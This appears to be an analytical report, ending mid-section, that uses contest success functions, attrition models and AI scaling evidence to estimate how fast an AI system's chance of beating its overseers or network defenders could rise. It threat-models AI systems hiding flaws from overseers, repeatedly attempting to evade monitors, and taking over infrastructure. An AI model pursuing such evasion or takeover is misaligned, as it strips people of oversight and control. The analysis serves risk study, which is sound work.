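# Steep contests between AI systems and human defenders

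## What a contest success function is and what makes one steep

A contest success function is a formula that takes the strengths of two opponents and gives each one's probability of winning. Economists use them to study lobbying, lawsuits, patent races, advertising, sport and war. Some are shallow, so a side twice as strong as its opponent still loses one time in three, while others are steep, so the same side wins almost every time.

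Every year, AI systems become more capable, meaning better at tasks in general. The people, institutions and tools that oversee these systems and keep computers and infrastructure secure change much more slowly. If an AI system acts against these defenders, its chances of winning could rise gradually as its capability grows, or they could stay near zero for a long time and then rise sharply. Which happens depends largely on how steep the contest is and on how much general capability adds to the system's strength in that contest, where strength means everything a side brings to it, both resources and skill.

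This report covers two kinds of contest. In oversight, an AI system does something its operators forbid, such as hiding a flaw in a program they asked it to write, and an overseer (a person or another AI system) checks its work. The overseer wins only if it catches the misconduct and stops it before the harm occurs. In security or open conflict, an AI system tries to take control of computers, infrastructure or territory, and the defenders win if they keep control or get it back.

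The chance of winning depends on whether "winning" refers to one attempt or to a whole campaign. An AI system with a 1% chance of getting past its overseer on each attempt has about a 63% chance of getting past at least once in a hundred independent attempts.

In *Contest functions*, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013) liken contest success functions to the production functions of economics, which turn labour and machinery into output. In a contest, the inputs are the two sides' efforts and the output is each side's probability of winning, which rises with its own effort and falls with its opponent's. Effort can be almost anything, from hours worked to military capacity, and is usually itself produced from many other inputs. The simplest contest success functions don't allow a draw, so the two probabilities add up to one.

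### The ratio form

The best-known contest success function comes from the study of rent seeking, the economists' name for spending resources to win privileges from government. Tullock (2001), in *Efficient Rent Seeking*, a chapter first published in 1980, disputed the common assumption that rivals for such a privilege together spend its full value. The underlying model is a raffle. In his introduction to Tullock's *The Rent-Seeking Society* (2005), Charles Rowley describes the version in one of Tullock's follow-up papers, in which each rival buys as many tickets as he likes and one random draw decides who gets the prize. A rival with twice as many tickets as his opponent wins two times in three.

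Tullock's formula also allows for contests that reward a lead more or less generously than a raffle does. As Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, restate the game, two players bid for a political favour, each pays his bid whatever happens, and the chance of getting the favour depends on the bids raised to some power. The higher bidder can still lose, because the politician may have other considerations or may judge the bids imperfectly. With an AI system on one side and defenders on the other, the formula is:

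p = A^m / (A^m + D^m)

Here p is the AI system's chance of winning, A is its strength, D is the defenders' strength, and the exponent m is the steepness, a number above zero. The defenders' chance is 1 − p. Yu (2026), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, calls m a discrimination parameter, and de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation*, give "technology parameter" and "elasticity" as alternative names. The AI system's odds of winning, p/(1 − p), equal (A/D)^m. Only relative strength matters, so 20 against 10 gives the same odds as 2,000 against 1,000.

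Take an AI system twice as strong as the defenders. At m = 1 its odds are 2 to 1, which is a 67% chance. At m = 3 the odds are 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1, and the chance is 89%. At m = 10 they are 1,024 to 1, and the chance is 99.9%. Smaller leads separate the cases in much the same way:

| AI system's strength as a multiple of the defenders' | m = 1 | m = 3 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 52% | 57% | 72% |
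| 1.5 | 60% | 77% | 98% |
| 2 | 67% | 89% | 99.9% |

At parity, when the two sides are equally strong, a 1% gain in relative strength adds about m/4 percentage points to the chance of winning, p. That is a quarter of a point at m = 1 and two and a half points at m = 10. Away from parity the same gain adds less, in proportion to p × (1 − p). Kuang, Lu and Zhu (2026), in *Dividing the Spoils*, call this product "closeness". They study teams that fight several separate battles and find that a manager should reward effort in a battle in proportion to its steepness, its closeness and the probability that it decides the whole contest. Even in a steep contest, a small gain in strength matters little when one side is far ahead. At a 99% chance of winning, an extra 1% of strength adds about a twenty-fifth of what it adds at parity.

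Most theoretical work uses a small m, mostly for mathematical convenience rather than because of how steep real contests are. Baye and colleagues note that economists have studied m = 1 the most. Under the usual calculation, two equal rivals should each bid m/4 of the prize's value. At m = 3, each would bid three-quarters of the prize for an even chance of winning it, and would do better to bid nothing. Above m = 2, no stable pair of fixed bids exists and the mathematics gets much harder. Jia and colleagues report that theorists often hold the exponent at 1 or below for technical reasons of this kind.

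The popularity of m = 1 is therefore no evidence that oversight or security is a shallow contest. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) recommends the m = 1 formula for cybersecurity investment problems, on the grounds that partial rewards and smooth payoffs suit them. This is a modelling choice, and it leaves open what the exponent would be if someone measured it, as economists have tried to do for wars.

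### The difference form

Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought that the ratio form had some implausible consequences. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative in which the chance of winning depends on the gap between the two strengths:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(A − D)))

Here e is the constant 2.718, and k sets how much each unit of lead affects the chance of winning. The formula's graph is a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and passes through 50% when the two sides are equal.

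One of Hirshleifer's objections to the ratio form was that a side that commits nothing loses everything, however little its opponent commits. His counterexample is a nation that surrenders, which may hope to keep something because the victor still has to use resources to find the spoils and carry them off. He reads p either as a chance of winning or as a share of the prize. In the difference form, a side that commits nothing against an opponent's 100 keeps 12% if k is 0.02 and about 2% if k is 0.04. Committing nothing can even be the best choice. In one of his numerical examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, and k is 0.04. The side that values it more commits about 66, and the other side's best reply is to commit nothing, which still leaves it a 6.7% chance of winning.

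His other complaint about the ratio form was that extra force doesn't help most at parity, as it does in the difference form. He argued from military experience that it should, because going from slightly fewer troops than the enemy to slightly more brings an enormous gain. Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, takes the same view and quotes Clausewitz in support. In the ratio form with m = 3, returns to extra strength start to fall once a side has 79% of its opponent's strength and a one-in-three chance of winning.

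This second complaint matters little in steep contests. At m = 10 the turning point comes at 98% of the opponent's strength and a 45% chance of winning, which is hard to distinguish from parity. The first complaint can be met without giving up the ratio form. Yu analyses functions with "headstarts", in which each side gets a fixed quantity on top of its strength raised to the power m. With m = 1 and a headstart of 10 on each side, defenders who commit nothing against an opponent's 100 still have a 10 in 120 chance of winning, or about 8%.

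The difference form also has a problem, because its results depend on scale. With k at 0.04, a side with 10 units against 5 wins 55% of the time, and a side with 100 against 50 wins 88% of the time, although each is twice as strong as its opponent. Ewerhart notes that several economists have proposed modified versions for this reason. The problem is awkward for studying AI, where strength might grow many times over and has no natural unit.

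Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to hold on an undifferentiated battlefield, with full information and weapons that stay effective, and the difference form to hold where there are refuges, where information is poor and where the winner gets tired or distracted. Computer security has some of these latter features. Defenders with offline backups, or with machines that an attacker has never found, have a refuge of sorts, so a formula that leaves them no chance would probably underestimate them.

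### When the stronger side always wins

As m grows, the curve of the ratio form approaches a step. In the limit, the stronger side wins with certainty, however small its lead, and equal sides each have an even chance. Economists call this limit the all-pay auction, because every bidder pays their bid and the highest bidder wins the prize.

A classroom game illustrates a steep contest. In a passage in the Cato Institute's *Rent Seeking 101*, Mike Munger, a political scientist at Duke University, offers $100 to the student who puts the most money in an envelope, and he keeps the contents of every envelope. A student who puts in $30 is certain to lose to one who puts in $31. Munger calls the game a Tullock lottery, but in a true Tullock lottery the $30 bid could still win. Under the ratio form, it would win 49% of the time at m = 1, 42% at m = 10 and not quite 4% at m = 100.

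Hirshleifer gives a military example, Frederick Lanchester's 1916 equations of combat, in which the larger force always wins after an adjustment for fighting effectiveness. At the opposite extreme, as m falls towards zero, each side's chance of winning approaches one half, regardless of strength. Jia and colleagues therefore interpret the exponent m as a measure of noise, with a low m meaning that luck plays a large part.

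### Log-odds and Elo ratings

Contests are easier to compare in log-odds than in probabilities, because probabilities bunch up near 0% and 100% and log-odds spread them out. The log-odds of winning are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing. A 10% chance has log-odds of about −2.2, an even chance 0, a 90% chance about 2.2 and a 99% chance about 4.6.

On this scale the ratio form becomes a straight line:

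log-odds = m × ln(A/D)

Each doubling of a side's relative strength adds about 0.69 × m to its log-odds of winning, whether it starts far behind or far ahead. Kuang and colleagues describe battles in general by their log-odds as a function of the logarithm of relative effort, and in the ratio form that function is a straight line with slope m. Since ln(A/D) equals ln A − ln D, Hirshleifer's ratio form is his difference form applied to the logarithms of the strengths, with m in place of k.

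Chess players have used this arithmetic for decades. Their Elo ratings put skill on a scale where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The rating formula gives a player's expected score, which counts a draw as half a win:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400))

*Aggregating Elo Ratings* (Seven, 2026) converts each rating R into a strength, 10^(R/400). The Elo formula for a player's chance of winning then becomes that player's strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths, which is Tullock's raffle with m = 1. A lead in Elo points is therefore the log-odds of winning in different units, with about 174 points to one unit of log-odds.

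Elo strength is calculated from the results of the games, so m is 1 here by construction, and this doesn't show that chess is a shallow contest. Finding out how steep chess is requires a measure of strength that doesn't come from the results, such as hours of study or computing power. If each doubling of computing power added 120 Elo points to a chess program, m would be 1 measured against computing power. If each doubling added 361 points, m would be 3. A steepness figure for oversight or security likewise means little unless we know which measure of strength it is based on.

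A single number for each side can also fail to capture their relative strength. Seven gives an example with three chess players who each have ratings of 2800, 2400 and 2000, but in different formats of the game. If chance picks the format, the first player beats the second 61% of the time, the second beats the third 61% of the time, and the third beats the first 61% of the time. No single rating for each player can reproduce all three results. An AI system could be very good at finding flaws in software and poor at deceiving an overseer, so strength has to refer to one particular contest.

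## How steady growth on one side changes who wins

In the ratio form, every doubling of an AI system's relative strength adds the same amount to its log-odds of winning. So if the defenders' strength stays fixed and the AI system's strength doubles at regular intervals, its log-odds rise in a straight line over time.

The chance of winning follows an S-curve instead. Take m = 1 and a system with an eighth of the defenders' strength, which wins 11% of the time. Successive doublings raise its chance to 20%, 33%, 50%, 67%, 80% and 89%. If T is the doubling time and t₀ is the date of parity, the chance of winning at time t is:

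p = 1 / (1 + 2^(−m(t − t₀)/T))

### How long the changeover takes

The changeover is the period in which the AI system's chance of winning goes from 10% to 90%. Its odds are 1 to 9 at the start and 9 to 1 at the end, so they have to rise 81-fold. The odds are relative strength raised to the power m, so strength only has to rise by the m-th root of 81. Counted in doublings:

changeover = 2 ln 9 / (m ln 2) = 6.34/m doublings of strength

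Going from 1% to 99% means multiplying the odds by 9,801, which takes 13.3/m doublings. If strength doubles every four months, the times are:

| Steepness | Growth in strength during the changeover | Doublings | Time from 10% to 90% | Time from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1 | 81-fold | 6.3 | 25 months | 53 months |
| m = 3 | 4.3-fold | 2.1 | 8.5 months | 18 months |
| m = 10 | 1.6-fold | 0.63 | 2.5 months | 5.3 months |

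The steepness m doesn't affect when the system reaches parity with the defenders. A system that starts with about a thousandth of their strength needs ten doublings to catch up, which take 40 months at four months each. But m does affect how often the system wins before then. Four months before parity, when it has half the defenders' strength, it wins 33% of the time at m = 1, 11% at m = 3 and 0.1% at m = 10. At m = 10, defenders therefore go from winning almost every time to losing half the time in four months.

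These figures are for a single attempt. If an AI system can make a hundred independent attempts and needs only one success, it has a 50% chance over the campaign when its chance per attempt is just 0.7%. That happens 7.2/m doublings before parity, or about 29 months at m = 1 and 10 months at m = 3. The changeover is also shorter for a campaign, at 4.5/m doublings. Real attempts are rarely independent, because defenders learn from the ones that fail, so these numbers probably overstate the attacker's chances.

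### What speeds the changeover up or slows it down

The formula depends on steepness and growth rate only through their product. A contest with m = 3 and strength that doubles every four months produces the same S-curve as one with m = 1 and strength that doubles every 40 days. A quick changeover therefore doesn't prove that a contest is steep, and estimating m requires measuring strength separately.

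Forecasting, though, requires only the product of m and the growth rate, not either value separately. If an AI system gets past its overseer in 1% of tests in January and 2% in March, its odds of success have doubled in two months. If its log-odds keep rising in a straight line, it will reach a 50% chance about 13 months after the January test and a 90% chance about six months after that. The forecast depends on that straight line and on large tests, since telling 1% from 2% with any confidence takes a thousand or more trials each time.

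If the defenders' strength grows too, the AI system gains on them at the difference between the two growth rates. If the system doubles its strength every four months and the defenders double theirs every year, it gains on them as fast as a system that doubles every six months gains on defenders of fixed strength. At m = 3, the changeover then takes about 13 months instead of 8.5. If both sides grow at the same rate, the system's chance of winning stays the same, and if the defenders grow faster, it falls.

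A single jump in the defenders' strength does less. If they double it once, say by hiring more staff and buying better tools, they delay the whole S-curve by the time the AI system takes to double its own strength. That delay is four months whether the contest is steep or shallow, and the curve keeps its shape.

The third influence is how capability translates into strength. General capability may count for more in some contests than in others. Suppose strength is capability raised to the power b. If b is 2, a system that becomes twice as capable becomes four times as strong. The steepness measured against capability is then b × m, and the changeover takes 6.34/(b × m) doublings of capability. A contest with m = 3 and b = 2 behaves like one with m = 6. If something other than capability limits the AI system, such as physical access to a building, b could be close to zero, and even large gains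 in capability would hardly change the outcome.

In the difference form, the log-odds of the AI system winning equal k times the gap between its strength and the defenders', so they depend on strength itself rather than its logarithm. If the defenders' strength stays constant, the log-odds rise in a straight line when the AI system's strength grows by a fixed amount each month, and they accelerate when its strength doubles at regular intervals. The AI system's chance of winning goes from 10% to 90% as it gains 4.39/k units of strength.

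With k = 0.04 and defenders at 100, the AI system has to go from 45 to 155. That is 1.8 doublings, or about seven months at four months per doubling. With defenders at 1,000, it has to go from 945 to 1,055, which takes less than three weeks. Near parity, k times the defenders' strength has the same role as m in the ratio form. The dependence on scale that bothered economists therefore affects the timing too, so a forecast from the difference form means little until someone has specified the units.

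### Where the four-month figure comes from

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task an AI agent can complete, which it calls a time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR (2026) puts the doubling time at 196 days for the whole series, which goes back to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Growth has been faster lately. In January 2026 a lead researcher on the original study wrote for METR that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, which is a doubling every three and a half months. The four-month doubling time in the table is a little slower than that.

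The length of the changeovers depends heavily on the doubling period chosen. At 196 days per doubling, the changeovers in the table would take 41, 14 and 4 months.

According to METR (2026), the statistical model behind these figures gives an agent with a 50% horizon of h a success rate of p on tasks of length h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). This means the agent's odds of success on a task are its horizon divided by the task's length, raised to the power β. The model is therefore a contest success function in the ratio form, with the task's length as the opponent's fixed strength and β as the steepness. An agent whose 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon has a β of 1. If β stayed at 1 and the horizon doubled every four months, the agent's success rate on tasks of any given length would go from 10% to 90% in about 25 months.

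Time horizons, however, come from tasks with no opponent, and nobody has shown that they measure strength in a contest. METR draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and chooses ones with clear instructions and automatic scoring. It reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. It also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The METR author who gave the sixfold figure complained that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. Four months is a round number used to illustrate the formula. A forecast about overseers or network defenders would first require an estimate of b for that contest.

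The curve for a whole set of tasks can also look different from the curves for individual tasks. METR's example is GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its average success rate changes gradually with task length because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Averaging a contest record over many different opponents could produce a shallow curve for the same reason, even if the chance of beating each one rose quite suddenly.

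### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

AI researchers have had a related debate since 2022 about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability "emergent" if small models lack it, larger models have it, and it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the small models' results. This alarmed some people because a dangerous ability might appear in the next model without warning.

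Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the suddenness came from how researchers scored the answers. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose an answer has five tokens and a grader gives credit only if all five are right. If the model gets each token right with probability q, and errors are independent, its score is q to the power 5. With q at 50% the score is 3%, at 70% it is 17%, at 90% it is 59% and at 98% it is 90%. As accuracy on each token improves steadily, the score stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly, and the rise is sharper for longer answers.

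Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the largest models appeared to gain the skill abruptly. When the researchers instead counted how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer, the same outputs showed steady improvement. They also added more test questions and found that even the small models scored above chance, which the earlier tests had been too short to show.

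They then looked at claimed cases of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92% of them appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. One required an exact match with the right answer, and the other gave full marks for a multiple-choice question only if the right option got the highest probability. They also produced the effect themselves. An image classifier's accuracy on handwritten digits rose gradually with its size, but an "emergent" ability appeared when they gave credit only for getting a whole set of digits right.

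Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reported Schaeffer's view that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities. The paper claimed only that earlier reports of emergent abilities in language models were probably a product of the analysis, and said explicitly that it was not claiming that models cannot display such abilities.

Later work has narrowed the claim without overturning it. Wei and colleagues had already checked three tasks under scoring rules that give partial credit, and the jumps remained under all of them. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and compared them by training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved smoothly as the loss fell. On the other four, all sets of exam questions or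 mathematical word problems, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Du and colleagues also found the threshold with continuous measures on the two exam sets where they tried them. One of these, the Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities), was already improving before the loss reached the threshold. They don't count that as progress on the task, but it is roughly what Schaeffer and colleagues would have predicted.

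*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, goes further and argues that the jumps remain under other metrics, citing modular arithmetic and several translation tasks. It also objects to the score that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect emergence. If four models of increasing size get 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, their results fall below the cut-off for emergence, although most people would call the last step a jump.

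Two more recent studies change what the disagreement is about. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times from different random starting points. On an addition task, runs of a given size tended to split into those that had learned the skill and those that hadn't. The split remained under a continuous measure of error, so scoring alone can't explain it. As the models got larger, the proportion of successful runs rose gradually, while the most common result jumped. They found a similar split when they partly reset existing models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and retrained them on exam questions. This is indirect evidence about larger models, because nobody can afford to train a frontier model 80 times.

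Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed single models through training. The probability that a model gave to the correct next token stayed very small, then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next, even though probability is a continuous measure. This happened when the model learned which earlier words to attend to, and inserting the learned patterns into the earlier copy recovered most of the skill. These models had at most 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

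*Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. In contests, strength may therefore grow less smoothly than the changeover formula assumes. An AI system whose strength depends on many separate skills, each learned at a different time, should still improve fairly evenly. But a system missing a single essential skill could gain a lot of strength at once when it learns that skill, and the formula would then give the wrong date and too long a changeover.

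### Why winning is different from a test score

The argument about scoring has a limit in oversight and security. Researchers can replace all-or-nothing scoring with partial credit, but a company whose network an attacker has taken over can't, because it cares about who controls the network, not how many of the attacker's steps succeeded. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the general point that the dispute depends both on a metric's mathematical form and on what it means for mastery of the task.

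Simon Lermen applied this to AI risk in a January 2026 LessWrong post, *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress*. He was answering critics of a scenario in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which an AI system acquires a set of dangerous abilities and takes over. The critics thought the gradual progress of recent years made such a sudden change unlikely. Lermen replied that they were watching the wrong quantity. Even if an AI system gained one IQ point a day, he wrote, it would shift relatively suddenly from outwitting people sometimes to outwitting them reliably. He compared this to chess ratings and to the quick disappearance of American horses after two centuries of steady improvement in engines.

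Lermen is right about the shape of the curve. When the log-odds of winning follow a straight line, the chance of winning follows an S-curve, and the chance of winning decides what happens to the defenders. But an S-curve can take a long time to play out. His IQ example fits the difference form, and its speed depends entirely on k. The changeover would take 11 days if a one-point lead turned an even chance into 60%, but 439 days if it turned an even chance into 50.25%. Lermen's example gives no reason to prefer one figure to the other.

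His evidence from programming allows a rough estimate of steepness. He says that Anthropic's models went from somewhat useful for coding in February 2025 to revolutionary in November of that year, without any change of method. If that were a move from 10% to 90% on some measure of success, and strength doubled every four months, the steepness would be about 2.8, which is moderate. But the estimate relies on his impression of the models, and programming isn't a contest against an opponent.

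The effect of steepness is clearest to someone who checks only once a year. Suppose an AI system wins 1% of the time at the first check and its strength doubles every four months, or eightfold in a year. At m = 1, its chance of winning rises to 7.5%, 39%, 84% and 98% at the next four checks, which few people would call sudden. At m = 3, it reaches 84% by the second check, and at m = 10 the system is practically certain to win by then. Lermen's reply therefore holds only to the extent that the product of steepness and growth is large, which he asserts but doesn't measure.

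Schaeffer and colleagues' advice about measurement still has some use here. Defenders who run many trials can plot the log-odds and see parity approaching while their failure rate is still tiny. Steep contests require far more trials, though. At m = 10, a system with half the defenders' strength wins about one trial in a thousand, and one with a quarter of their strength wins about one in a million. Defenders can test an overseer thousands of times, but they can't repeat a war that often.

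Lermen acknowledges that the dangerous abilities might arrive at different times, which would let people study some of them before the whole set is complete. He doubts this would help much. He expects the abilities to arrive close together because they all depend on general intelligence, and he notes that if one arrives late, the others will be well developed by then.

### Thresholds, and whether speed matters

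Yudkowsky and Soares make a related case in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They acknowledge that METR's curve looks smooth but argue that smooth inputs can have abrupt results. Their example is nuclear fission. The reaction in a lump of uranium dies out if each neutron produces slightly fewer than one new neutron on average, and grows exponentially if each produces slightly more than one. Adding a little uranium can take the lump from the first case to the second without any change in the underlying physics.

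The arithmetic of a nuclear chain reaction resembles that of a very steep contest. If a thousand neutrons each produce 0.99 new ones on average, and so on for a thousand generations, almost certainly none are left. At 1.01, there are about 21 million. The ratio between the two rates, about 1.02, has been raised to the thousandth power, much as the ratio form raises relative strength to the power m. The reaction is so steep because each generation builds on the last. The closest parallel that Yudkowsky and Soares offer is AI systems that build better AI systems. In the changeover formula, such a loop would appear as a shrinking doubling time. Halving the doubling time halves the changeover time, at any steepness.

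Their other example is human evolution. Human brains resemble chimpanzee brains but are three or four times larger, and they grew gradually. Only humans have been to the moon. If we treat this as a contest that humans win 99% of the time and measure capability by brain size, b × m is between 3 and 4. This is weak evidence, because it is a single case that people cite for its lopsided outcome, and because brain size alone doesn't explain the gap. Humans have also accumulated tools and knowledge over thousands of generations. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that nobody knows what carried humans over the threshold, or how close AI systems are to one.

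None of this requires a discontinuity. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes discontinuous progress from progress that is fast but continuous, and argues that people often confuse the two. The S-curve of a contest is continuous unless m is infinite. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Katja Grace (2018) thought that someone could take over the world without a step change in anything, but that this was less likely than a takeover with one. Steady growth in a steep contest is one way a takeover could happen without a step change.

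Yudkowsky and Soares don't think their conclusion depends on speed. They argue that AI systems that keep improving will eventually surpass people, whether it takes months or decades, and that thresholds only make it more urgent to act early. In *What if AI is developed only slowly, and it slowly integrates with society?*, another page of the supplement, they describe their predictions as about endpoints, not pathways. The changeover formula gives the same result as long as its assumptions hold. With fixed defenders and steady growth, the AI system's chance of winning approaches certainty at any m above zero, and a low m only delays this.

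*What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* takes the opposite view, that a gradual ramp-up is very valuable. ("FOOM" is slang for an AI system that improves itself explosively fast.) During a slow transition, people can study systems that are nearly as capable as the dangerous ones and use those systems' labour to make the next generation safe. In the formula, the defenders' strength would then start to grow during the changeover, partly because of AI. If they began to match the AI system's growth rate when it had half their strength, its chance of winning at m = 3 would stay at 11% for as long as they kept pace.

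## Where steepness comes from

The changeover formula takes the steepness m as given. Steepness is hard to measure before a contest takes place, but economists and mathematicians know a good deal about which features of a contest raise it.

### Little room for luck

Luck makes a contest shallower. Suppose each side's performance is its strength (A for the AI system, D for the defenders) multiplied by a random luck factor, and the better performance wins. The AI system then wins if the defenders' luck factor is less than A/D times its own.

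Jia and colleagues describe the distribution of luck that turns this into the ratio form. If both sides draw their luck independently from what statisticians call an inverse exponential distribution with parameter m, the chance that one side's luck is less than x times the other's is:

x^m / (1 + x^m)

Substituting A/D for x gives exactly the ratio form, with the same m. If luck adds to strength instead of multiplying it, the result is the difference form or a similar form based on the normal curve.

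The parameter m sets how widely luck varies. In half of all contests, the luckier side's luck factor is at least 3^(1/m) times the other side's, which is 3 times at m = 1, 1.4 times at m = 3 and 1.1 times at m = 10. A side with half its opponent's strength needs to be more than twice as lucky to win, which is common at m = 1 and very rare at m = 10.

Anything that makes both sides perform more consistently therefore raises m. A human reviewer who is alert in the morning and tired by the evening adds noise to an oversight contest. A program that applies the same test every time removes some of that noise, so the contest probably becomes steeper. A steeper contest helps the defenders while they are ahead and hurts them once they fall behind.

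Some contests have m = 1 because they work like Tullock's raffle. Jia and colleagues describe a model by Baye and Hoppe in which firms compete for a patent. Each firm pays for a number of independent trials, each trial produces an idea of random quality, and the firm with the best idea gets the patent. Every trial is equally likely to produce the best idea, so a firm's chance of winning is its share of all the trials.

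A race to find one flaw in a piece of software could work the same way. If an AI system and the defenders both search at random, a system that searches twice as fast as the defenders finds the flaw first two times in three. This holds only while both sides make the same kind of trial. A system that can recognise flaws the defenders would never notice has a larger advantage than its search speed alone would give it.

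Persuasion can produce the ratio form too. Two of the same economists, Skaperdas and Vaidya, modelled a trial in which the plaintiff and the defendant each spend effort gathering evidence. The judge starts with prior odds of guilt and multiplies them by the ratio of the two sides' evidence, raised to a power. If evidence grows in proportion to effort, and the judge convicts with a probability equal to the resulting belief, that power is the steepness.

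An overseer deciding whether an AI system's account of its work is honest is in a similar position. The overseer's decision rule matters as much as the evidence. If the judge in this model always convicts when the belief in guilt passes 90%, and evidence follows effort without error, the outcome becomes a step function of effort.

### Attrition

Lanchester's equations describe two forces that wear each other down. In the version for aimed fire, X fighters face Y fighters. Each fighter on the first side eliminates a opponents per hour, and each fighter on the second side eliminates b. So X falls at the rate bY, and Y falls at the rate aX. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, divides one equation by the other and integrates, which gives a quantity that stays the same throughout the battle:

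aX² − bY² = constant

If this constant is positive, X can never reach zero, so the first side wins. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness times the square of its numbers, hence the name "square law". With equal weapons and 1,000 fighters against 800, the constant is 1,000,000 − 640,000, or 360,000. The larger force wins with 600 survivors, the square root of 360,000.

The linear law applies when extra fighters can't all join in. In hand-to-hand combat, a fighter at the back of the crowd has nobody to hit, so neither side's rate of loss depends on total numbers. The same division gives aX − bY = constant, and 1,000 against 800 leaves 200 survivors. Artillery that fires blindly into an area also follows the linear law, because more guns fire more shells but each shell hits fewer people as the target thins out. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule*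 (2025) assigns the linear law to ancient combat and modern indirect fire, and the square law to direct fire.

Under the square law, a force outnumbered ten to one must be 100 times as effective as its enemy to match it, while under the linear law it need only be ten times as effective. This difference matters for AI because an AI system can gain strength either by running more copies or by making each copy more capable. If every copy can act against every defender at once, doubling the number of copies adds as much strength as quadrupling each copy's effectiveness.

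MacKay adds a case in which the larger force can't use its numbers even with aimed fire. If a few highly effective fighters face a crowd, they always have someone to shoot at, while most of the crowd can't find a target. At least the early part of such a battle follows the linear law, and the small force can win that part even if it would lose under the square law. Human defenders who vastly outnumber an AI system but can rarely locate it could be in the same position as the crowd.

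With either law the stronger side always wins, so the outcome is a step. Real fights involve luck, and Kearney and Martin (2019), in *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat*, put it back. In their version, fighters fall one at a time, and the odds that the next casualty comes from one side or the other equal the ratio of the two sides' current firepower. For large forces with equal weapons under the square law, the chance that the side with X fighters wins is close to Φ(θ). Here Φ is the cumulative probability of the normal curve, and θ measures the lead in units of accumulated luck:

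θ = ½(X² − Y²) / √((X³ + Y³)/3)

They checked this against the exact answer for 12 fighters against 10. The exact chance that the larger group wins is 76.8%, and the approximation gives 77%. If both forces grow tenfold, the lead in the numerator grows a hundredfold and the accumulated luck in the denominator only about 32-fold. The same approximation for the linear law is θ = (X − Y)/√(X + Y). With five fighters against every four, the smaller force's chance of an upset falls quickly with size:

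| Forces | Chance of an upset, linear law | Chance of an upset, square law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 against 8 | 32% | 21% |
| 100 against 80 | 7% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 against 800 | about one in 800,000 | less than one in a trillion |

Near parity, the steepness m measured against numbers is about 2 times the square root of the size of each force under the square law, and about 1.1 times that square root under the linear law. With 100 fighters on each side, m is about 20 under the square law and 11 under the linear law. Measured against the effectiveness of each fighter, the square-law figure is half as large, or about 10.

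Mathematicians call the case of equal weapons the OK Corral problem, after the 1881 gunfight in Arizona. *On death processes and urn models* (2011) credits Williams and McIlroy with a result on the average number of survivors and Kingman with the limiting distribution. The number of survivors of an even fight grows as the three-quarters power of the number on each side, according to a theorem in *A random walk among random graphs* (2024). By Kearney and Martin's formula, a fight of 1,000 against 1,000 leaves the winners with about 187 survivors on average, while the deterministic law predicts none. Even a perfectly matched fight therefore usually ends with a clear winner.

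Kearney and Martin point out that a weaker group can win only if it first draws level, and from there each side has an even chance. The probability that the two sides ever become equal is therefore twice the probability of an upset, or about 1.1% for 100 against 80. Defenders who start stronger in a contest of this kind would see their lead disappear before they lost, but a single successful break-in wouldn't give them that warning.

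These steepness figures are much higher than we should expect in real wars. MacKay notes that Lanchester's laws fit records of actual battles poorly. The random version of the laws also treats each casualty as an independent event, but in a real battle a bad order or a broken code affects thousands of fighters at once.

### Many rounds

Attrition is one example of a more general effect. When a contest consists of many small rounds and the side that wins most of them wins overall, luck averages out. A side with a 55% chance of winning each independent round wins a best-of-9 contest about 62% of the time and a best-of-101 contest about 84% of the time.

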